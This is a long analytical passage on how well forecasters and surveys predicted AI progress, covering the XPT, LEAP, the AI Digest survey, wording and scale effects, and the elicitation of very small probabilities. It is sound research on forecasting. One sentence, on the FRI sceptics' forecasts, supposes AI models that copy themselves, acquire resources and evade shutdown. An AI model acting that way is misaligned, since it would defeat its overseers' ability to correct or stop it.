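For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so 2.3% is apparently the superforecasters' probability that this would happen in 2025 or earlier. FRI describes the other figures as the probabilities of the "achieved outcomes". Forecasters predicted those scores on a continuous scale, so each of these figures is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

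If each figure is the probability forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the actual one, a low figure doesn't always mean the forecast was bad. A calibrated forecaster should see a figure below 10% one time in ten, and below 50% half the time. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY means the result was only slightly above their median.

The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 3 in 100,000, but this exaggerates how poorly they forecast. Each threshold is the actual result, so multiplying the probabilities gives a small product for any forecaster. Four results exactly at a forecaster's median would give 1 in 16. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such probabilities, corrects for this. By this method, a perfectly calibrated group would get a product as small as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time. The experts' product is 2 in 1,000, and a calibrated group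 would get one that small about 13% of the time.

Even these figures assume that the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so one wrong belief about that could have caused all four misses. If the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four happening was 2.3% by the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% by the experts'. The XPT is therefore better evidence of one large mistake by the superforecasters than of four separate ones, and the experts' mistake was smaller.

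The last column of the table also suggests that the two groups had one underlying disagreement, because the experts' odds were roughly three or four times the superforecasters' in every row. This ratio would probably have varied more if the groups had disagreed about mathematics, exam questions and reading for unrelated reasons.

The superforecasters erred partly because they didn't know how good AI already was. According to Steinhardt, they initially gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stage, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

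### Accuracy beyond AI

Across all settled questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' answers to other questions must therefore have made up for their AI forecasts.

Climate technology may have been one such area, because both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

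The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. This could be because they knew the field, or because specialists tend to expect fast progress in the technology they work on, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI.

FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

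This result is limited evidence against AI forecasts. FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change faster. A forecast in October 2022 that the record MATH score would stay the same would have been 19 points too low by June 2023. Still, departing from trends didn't improve people's accuracy on average in this comparison, so anyone forecasting AI progress should have to justify doing it.

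Another hope for the tournament was that it would show whose views about the long run deserve the most trust. For example, people who did well on the settled questions might have been either more worried or less worried about extinction by 2100 than people who did badly. FRI found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and several kinds of long-run risk forecast, and none were statistically significant.

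That doesn't show that good forecasters have no insight into long-run risks. With only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's accuracy score, which pushes any real correlation towards zero. But the XPT's scores so far give no reason to consider either the worried or the unworried forecasters more credible. More questions settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so their odds differ by a factor of almost ten, much more than on any of the four benchmarks.

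### LEAP's short-term forecasts

FRI's later panel, LEAP, repeats its surveys regularly, so its members can take earlier surprises into account. In November and December 2025, FRI asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

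The miss is somewhat smaller than it looks. As a reader noted under the post, the set contained only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. When FRI asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, but only two of these were new. An expert forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems, and 13% or 15% would have meant the same. The panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, and they may still be right.

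LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon began to look too low even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR's estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 8 May, before the survey closed. If Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model is right, all three medians are already too low.

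The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double roughly every seven months, since going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings and 8.4 months were left in the year. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast looks much like an extension of METR's slow long-run trend.

Superforecasters no longer stand out for expecting slow progress. On both of LEAP's questions about METR's 80% time horizon, their medians implied faster progress than the experts' did. They also now expect AI to be more important than they did before. In 2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half of the gap between them.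 The change shows that superforecasters respond to evidence about AI, but not that their new numbers are correct.

Extrapolation worked better for AI's own forecasting ability. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) linearly extrapolated language models' scores on ForecastBench and projected that they would match superforecasters' accuracy in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best systems have probably caught up already. That timing is well inside the interval, but a 25-month interval is a weak test of the forecast. The result could still change, because the confidence intervals for the scores overlap and many of the questions haven't resolved.

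### The 2025 survey

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, provides the best evidence that people can forecast AI benchmarks well. Respondents predicted the end-of-2025 results on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 forecasters with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
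| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The forecasters who explained it reasoned, sensibly, that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies not to report high scores, for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking skills.

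The near-perfect median on FrontierMath is less impressive because some people had much less progress left to predict. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model part-way through the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7% before the late responses came in. The RE-Bench result is also limited because it covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that stronger models might have scored higher. Some participants hadn't looked closely at RE-Bench and predicted scores above its theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

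The survey's participants weren't typical forecasters. They mostly came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their expectation of fast progress doesn't seem to explain why the survey did better than the XPT, because participants with later dates for human-level AI were slightly more accurate than the rest, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that all the participants were forecasting only one year ahead.

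The survey's respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic respondents tended to triple the value they were given, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

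Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three increases happened. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge calibration well, but the median forecast was furthest off for the category that includes biological risks.

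A 2025 FRI study found the same problem among specialists. FRI asked biology and biosecurity experts, along with superforecasters, when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that o3 could already do it. Epoch AI sees the study as further evidence that forecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology. However, the test measures knowledge, and a model that matches virologists on it may still be of limited help to a novice in a real laboratory.

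### Forecasts that were too fast

Ajeya Cotra placed third among 421 participants in the AI Digest survey, even though she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, just over half the actual figure. Her errors were roughly the opposite of what the common view would predict, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's practical use.

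Cotra may have been too cautious in her forecast for 2026. Her median for the best 50% time horizon was 24 hours, but after METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, she replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She had a reason to raise her forecast, since Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least some of the time. However, METR's tasks may be too short to show whether she was right to quadruple it.

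Other forecasters have moved their dates later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, after the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible for 2025 didn't happen.

Some forecasts have since moved back towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of fast AI progress. At the beginning of 2026, he gave a 50% chance that by late 2029 an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Three months later his median was mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The reasons included new models and a new version of METR's measurements.

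Metaculus forecasts have also changed direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast arrival of general AI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, or around 2030. By July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032. Nobody can score these dates yet, and good forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But if a median can move by more than a year in three months, it matters little whether it falls in June or September.

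Revisions can reveal a bias even before a question resolves. If a forecaster expects next month's news to raise her probability for a fixed milestone, she should raise it now. Her increases and decreases should therefore roughly cancel out on average. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates, like the one on Metaculus up to 2025, suggests that forecasters kept reacting too little to news. Forecasts then moved towards later dates, which makes it harder to say whether forecasters still underreact.

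### Would finer grades have helped?

In the Olympiad forecasts, the decimal place mattered much less than how low the forecast was. When AI reached the gold level, the superforecasters' 2.3% received a log score of −3.77. Rounding it to 2% would have lowered the score by about 0.14, to −3.91. The experts' 8.6% scored −2.45, about 1.3 higher than the superforecasters' forecast.

Rounding to seven equal bins would have raised the superforecasters' forecast from 2.3% to 7.1% and improved their score to −2.64. Such rounding also helped overconfident forecasters in the GJP data.

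A reader who knew how biased the forecasts were could correct them and keep the distinctions between them. For example, multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.5 would bring all four of their XPT forecasts close to the experts', while preserving their order and the distances between them in log-odds. But the right correction depends on the group, the year and the question. A reader might have learned from the XPT always to expect more AI progress than the median forecaster did. In 2025, that rule would have improved the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue but made the SWE-bench forecast worse, and anything more than a tiny adjustment would have made the RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts worse too.

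## How do the wording and the answer scale change the number?

Multiplying a group's odds by 3.5 makes sense only if its numbers reliably reflect what its members believe, and often they don't. People asked the same question in a different form can give a very different number, and the change is sometimes much larger than the step from one grade to the next.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

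The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run it since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part in October 2023. For questions about timing, a random half of the respondents say how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half get the fixed-years framing and give the chance that the milestone will be feasible within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Each person gets the same framing throughout.

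A researcher with one settled belief would give matching answers to both questions. If she thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, she should say "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely the milestone is within 20 years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers before any curve-fitting. The survey asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do so for every occupation.

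| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, researchers who named a year gave a 50% chance at 20 years, while those who named a chance gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. If one of the two 20-year figures is right, using the other raises the expected Brier score by 0.04, about 24 times the increase from rounding a calibrated forecaster's probabilities into seven equal bins.

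The form of the question can matter as much as which expert answers it. When AI Impacts asked about automating the work of retail salespeople, the median researcher who gave a probability put it at 50% by 2043. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose a year later than 2043. Adamczewski notes that naming a year led to earlier forecasts throughout the survey.

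One plausible reason is that each form of the question gives people a number to start from. Someone with only a vague belief about the year 2043 may start at a low probability and not raise it enough when asked for a probability, or start at a near date and not move it late enough when asked for a date. AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected, so the form that produces earlier dates may prove more accurate. But that would be one bias offsetting another, and it wouldn't help on questions where forecasters were too optimistic.

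### Every task and every occupation

The table's two columns, tasks and occupations, differ even more than the two forms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* combined both forms, fitted curves to the answers, and put the 50% point at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

This gap is large, and it also looks like a contradiction. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The chance for occupations should then be at least as high as the chance for tasks, but at 20 years it is 2%, compared with 30% for tasks.

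The questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question came with an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles.

The instruction can't explain much of the gap. Suppose disruption would rule out full automation, and the chance without disruption is 30% in both cases. The chance of major disruption to science within 20 years would have to be about 93% to bring 30% down to 2%. The earlier questions about jobs might explain more, but if so, the order of the questions is moving the forecast by decades.

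Another possibility is that researchers consider the two milestones different. One of the researchers behind LEAP, replying to a critic of the panel, said that people can reasonably disagree about whether doing all tasks amounts to doing all occupations. Someone might think, for example, that a surgeon's job includes responsibilities that no list of tasks captures. The answers could then be consistent, but a reader who sees only "human-level AI by 2047" will still misunderstand what the researchers forecast.

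Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the wording stays the same. Almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Both changes were smaller than the gap between the two wordings, but because both were toward earlier dates, there is good reason to believe that researchers came to expect faster progress, even though it is hard to say what date they expected.

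AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It reports answers the researchers gave in 2024 and describes their expectations as "sooner than we thought". This survey supports claims about change, like that one, best. However, the answers are already two years old, and a great deal has happened since.

Adamczewski suggests that one might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable, instead of saying that experts disagree. He still pools both wordings and both forms into one curve, because readers will otherwise pick the result they prefer. The pooled median gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But 2073 is a compromise between groups who answered different questions, and few individual researchers may believe it.

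### How the options divide the probability

A survey can also ask for a probability for each outcome on a list, and the answers then depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this *partition dependence* in a 2005 paper. In their account, people start by giving every option an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one option into three therefore raises the total probability people give it.

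Fox and Clemen found the effect both for lists of separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis still showed it.

The size of this effect can be roughly estimated with a simple model in which a forecaster's answer for each option is a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on the probability she believes and one-quarter on an equal split among the options. The table applies the model to two milestones, to which she privately gives a 48% and a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

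| Options in the survey | Answer if she believes 48% | Answer if she believes 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2027; later or never | 48.5% | 13.3% |
| By the end of 2027; 2028–2029; 2030–2034; later or never | 42.3% | 7.0% |
| By the end of 2026; first half of 2027; second half of 2027; later or never | 54.8% | 19.5% |

The one-quarter weight is invented, and a real forecaster would probably adjust more for something she thinks almost impossible. But even half this effect would be much larger than the difference between 48% and 50%. It would also distort low probabilities the most, because an equal share is many times her real belief there.

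Bins for benchmark scores have the same problem. Whoever chooses them puts some of their own expectations into the answers. In August 2021, a survey about the MATH benchmark might have offered five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. A respondent with no idea what to expect, who split her probability equally among them, would have given a 60% chance to a score above 40%. Another survey might have offered "below 10%", "10–15%", "15–20%", "20–30%" and "above 30%", which would have looked sensible because the record was 6.9%. The same respondent would then have given at most a 20% chance to a score above 40%. The best score the following June was 50.3%, so the cruder bins would have produced the better forecast, by luck.

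A dispute about LEAP turned on this point. FRI had asked its panel which of three scenarios would best match AI progress by the end of 2030, and the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. That leaves 49% for moderate progress. (These are the shares of the panel that experts expected to choose each scenario, which FRI at first reported as probabilities.)

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The scenarios include no option for stagnation or small improvements.

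One of the researchers behind the panel replied that the question asks for the best match, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower. He added that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The three options leave nothing out, as he says, but partition dependence can occur even with a complete list because people spread probability over the options they see. If FRI had split "slow" into "hardly any progress" and "some progress", the two together would probably have received more than 28%. The critic proposes the right test, which is to give different versions of the question to different people and compare the answers.

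Without such a test, the effects of other differences between surveys can be mistaken for an effect of the answer scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. People chose from bins, and before the event the median answer was in the 40–60% bin. The question was adapted from an AI Impacts survey in which researchers typed in their own numbers and the median was 5%. Bins may account for part of the difference. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, so the comparison can't show how much.

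### Round numbers

When people type in their own numbers, they heavily favour some values, a pattern statisticians call *heaping*. Almost half of the GJP's forecasts were multiples of ten, and the medians in the table of AI Impacts' results are nearly all round too. Answers in years heap as much as percentages do, with medians of 20, 40, 50, 70 and 100 years. A researcher who answers "20 years" in two successive surveys has made her predicted date later by the time between them, perhaps without having thought about it.

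The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied heaping in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans with many questions about the percent chance of future events. Their paper *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) proposes inferring each person's rounding habits from all of her answers. If she uses only 0%, 50% and 100%, her 50% could stand for any belief from about 25% to 75%. If she uses all the multiples of ten, it probably stands for a belief between 45% and 55%. An analyst can then treat each answer as an interval, which is much narrower for someone who writes 37% and 62% elsewhere.

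In later work with Pamela Giustinelli, they found that about half of the respondents used finer numbers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. Only about one in twenty did the opposite.

An answer of 50% needs special care because some people use it to mean "I don't know". One forecaster may say 50% because the arguments balance, and another because she has never considered the question. The interval method can distinguish them only if their other answers differ.

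Heaping also makes medians look steadier than the beliefs behind them. Suppose everyone whose belief lies between 3% and 7% writes 5%. The median answer will stay at 5% as the median belief rises from 3% to 7%, then jump once the median belief passes 7%.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey included four differently phrased questions about human extinction or something comparable. Its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This is good evidence that the median researcher's answer doesn't swing between 0.1% and 50% with the phrasing, but weaker evidence that phrasing has no effect, since 5% and 10% are the two most convenient small numbers to write. Respondents gave a percentage for all four questions, so the results can't show whether another scale would have changed the answers.

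### Chances below 1%

The largest known effect of an answer scale on forecasts of this kind comes from a survey that FRI ran alongside the XPT in 2022. According to a post Williams wrote with FRI, the respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered as a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other risks, such as being struck by lightning. The question covered extinction from any cause, although people sometimes cite the result as if it concerned only AI.

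The second number is 750,000 times smaller than the first, a difference of 13.6 in log-odds. The XPT's experts put the same risk at 6% and its superforecasters put it at 1%, a difference of 1.8. FRI later brought together 22 people with especially strong views on AI for a debate. Half of them put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the other half put it at 0.1%, but even these groups were only 5.8 apart.

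The median answer of 1 in 15 million is a doubtful measure of what people believed, even though the scale allowed them to express it. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which means a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of dying out in any given 77 years. The median answer would make humanity more than a thousand times safer than that, from all causes including nuclear war. People who see a list of tiny risks may pick a tiny number, much as a percent sign may lead them to pick a whole number between 1 and 99.

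Other surveys of the public show the same instability. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several online studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which the median chance of extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000. The averages stayed between 11% and 18%, largely because a minority in each study, between 11% and 18% of people, gave a chance of at least 50%.

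The Forecasting Research Institute's test changed both the format and the examples. Two readers who discussed it under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so odds would lower the answers even without examples. The other expected the examples to account for most of the effect, and proposed a replication in which one group sees percentages with very rare examples, such as a newborn becoming US president, and another sees odds with common ones, such as a coin landing tails. Adding two groups with the remaining combinations would separate the effects completely.

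### Are experts and superforecasters less affected?

An FRI employee who joined the discussion thought the format would have less influence on the XPT's experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. The employee also said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

The reader who had raised the issue accepted this, but pointed out that "less" could still be a lot. If asking for odds lowered the public's answers by a factor of a million, it might still lower the experts' by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction would then become 1 in 100,000.

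The XPT's data offer some indirect evidence of how people use a percentage scale. Its superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, so at least half of them were willing to give percentages well below 1%. The public's median of 5% suggests that the typical graduate was unwilling to go that low.

But the same superforecasters gave 1% for extinction from all causes, while the three named causes add up to only 0.46%. Medians don't have to add up, and there are other causes, but it's odd that causes nobody thought worrying enough to name would make up more than half of the total. Perhaps people tend to answer 1% when a question is broad and give smaller numbers when it is narrow.

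Superforecasters also gave most of the answers of exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 31 zeros across four sets of the XPT's forecasts, each with about 160 answers, and 25 of those zeros came from superforecasters. Few careful people can believe that extinction is strictly impossible, so these are probably very small numbers rounded to zero, which suggests that people who are willing to use small numbers don't always choose among them carefully.

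Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the XPT's numbers may be too high or too low, but are useful as a record of how groups compare. That comparison is fair if both groups answered in the same format and the format affected them equally, but nobody has shown this.

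### Tetlock and Taleb on rare events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, doubts that tournaments can teach anything about rare disasters. In a 2022 paper, he and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". They are concerned with quantities that have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. For example, one world war can kill more people than hundreds of small conflicts, so being right about the small ones is of little use. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of record-breaking events from the largest ones on record, and they argue for precaution wherever a risk threatens a whole system.

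Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments, with their short deadlines and their events of 10% to 90%, never aimed to measure such risks. They use the theory of signal detection to explain what better forecasting can and can't do. Anyone who raises alarms has to accept some false ones in order to catch more of the real events, and skill improves the terms of that trade. Their approximate figures are:

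| Real events caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, superforecasting improves the trade-off, while Taleb's argument is about which row to choose. Someone who fears a catastrophe might choose the bottom row despite its many false alarms.

The table looks much less encouraging for rare events. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a disaster. A superforecaster who catches half of such disasters raises a false alarm in 16% of the other cases, which makes about 320 false alarms for every disaster caught. That is about half the regular forecaster's 620, but a government that acted on every alarm would still nearly always be wasting its money. This calculation even assumes that superforecasters are as skilled on rare events as on ordinary ones.

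Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods probably fall towards zero as events become rarer. They see sound statistical reasons for this, and say that neither side of the debate knows how rare events must be before it happens. Proving good calibration for very rare events could take centuries.

Tetlock and colleagues' best counterargument is that people also need probabilities to decide which precautions to take. Taleb and his colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous. To reject the claim that the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the Earth while taking a pandemic seriously, a person has to judge the first less likely. If no such judgement were possible, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if his briefers had raised their estimate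 of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether knowing the briefers' track records would have made him more likely to act.

Taleb's side is right that a record on events of 10% to 90% doesn't prove skill at 0.1%, and the other side is right that refusing to name a number doesn't remove the need to rank dangers. For AI milestones, the size of the forecast therefore matters. Reasonable forecasts for the 40-hour milestone run from 25% to 88%, which is within the range that IARPA's questions covered, even though the subject is new. The superforecasters' 2.3% for a gold-level Olympiad result was below that range from the start. GJP forecasters often went down to 1% or 2% as a deadline approached and the event still hadn't happened, but that is much easier than giving 2.3% to a technical advance three years ahead.

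### Methods for very small probabilities

The simplest remedy is a scale with more room at the low end. On a log-odds scale, or one marked 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each step is equally wide, so a forecaster doesn't have to fit every probability below 1% into a tiny space. A related design keeps the ordinary percentage scale but adds a magnified section for 0% to 1%.

In a study of swine flu published in 2011, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked people who put a risk between 0% and 1% a follow-up question with finer options in that range. Many who would otherwise have counted as saying "no risk" chose a small number above zero. The follow-up recovers distinctions that a percentage scale misses, but those distinctions may not be accurate.

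The endpoints of a magnified scale can also affect the answer. On a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the midpoint is about 1 in 300. If the scale continues to 1 in 10 billion, the midpoint is about 1 in 300,000. Someone without a clear view who marks the middle will give a number a thousand times smaller on the longer scale. This is another case of partition dependence, so researchers who use such a scale should vary its length between respondents and report how much the answers change.

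Comparing an event with known risks gives forecasters a firmer basis for their estimates. An interviewer can ask whether the event is more or less likely than drawing a particular card from a pack (1 in 52) or getting ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024), instead of asking for a number directly. The examples should range from likely to very unlikely. A list of only very unlikely events, such as lightning strikes, encourages tiny answers, and FRI's survey may have had this effect. Games of chance also make better examples than accidents, because most people don't know how likely lightning is to strike them.

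Another approach is to have people rank events before they give any numbers. Ranking is easier, and it exposes contradictions. A researcher who has to rank "machines can do every task" and "machines can do every occupation" by date will notice that one seems to imply the other, and can decide how she thinks they differ. The XPT's forecasts pass a simple ranking test, because both groups gave extinction a lower probability than catastrophe. Its superforecasters gave 9% to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years and 1% to extinction, while its experts gave 20% and 6%. But ranking doesn't determine how high the probabilities should be, since dividing all four numbers by 1,000 would preserve the order.

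The ratios between forecasts can reveal more than their order. The superforecasters' numbers imply that about one such catastrophe in nine would end in extinction, and the experts' imply about three in ten. An interviewer can ask directly for this conditional chance, which is large enough for people to have some feel for. If someone answers one in a hundred when her other forecasts imply one in nine, at least one of her numbers has to change.

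The sceptics in FRI's group of 22 gave forecasts that fit together. They put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. They also gave roughly a 1% chance that an organisation like METR would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and said that such a finding would raise their extinction estimate to 1%. This route contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which leaves 0.09% for everything else. If they had said that the finding would raise their estimate to 20%, this route alone would have contributed 0.2%, twice their total. The consistency suggests that they meant 0.1% as more than a way to write "almost zero", though it doesn't make the figure correct.

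How well these methods work on forecasts of rare events is still mostly unknown. FRI named better elicitation of low probabilities as one of five research aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and one of LEAP's researchers has said that the panel includes tests of framing. Researchers can easily test whether a method makes answers more consistent, but to test whether it makes them more accurate, they need forecasts of rare events whose outcomes are known.

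Asking in two forms is also useful for more likely milestones. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year and in which year it would reach eight hours. Both questions are about the same curve, so each group's two median answers together imply a growth rate.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time, April to December 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
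| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

The last column counts to the end of the median year, so the doubling times would be somewhat shorter if the groups meant the middle of that year. The medians may also come from different people within each group, and a few may have allowed for METR failing to measure such long tasks. Even so, an increase in doubling time from 7 months to more than three years is hard to explain as a considered forecast. It seems more likely that people answered "how long by December?" by extending a trend and "in what year?" by choosing a round date that felt far enough away. If each expert saw the two doubling times her answers imply, she could change one answer or explain why she expects progress to slow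 so sharply in 2027.

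## How precise can a forecast be when the test or the settlement rule is uncertain?

Even when a question is worded clearly and a forecaster reports exactly what she believes, she has to allow for how someone will later judge the answer. A system might reach a milestone without anyone testing it, or get a passing score because the test is faulty. If she gives the milestone a probability of p, her forecast for the question should be

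chance of yes = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Here m is the chance that the question settles as no even though a system has reached the milestone, and f is the chance that it settles as yes even though none has. The table uses 10% for m and 2% for f.

| Belief about the milestone | Forecast for the question |
| --- | --- |
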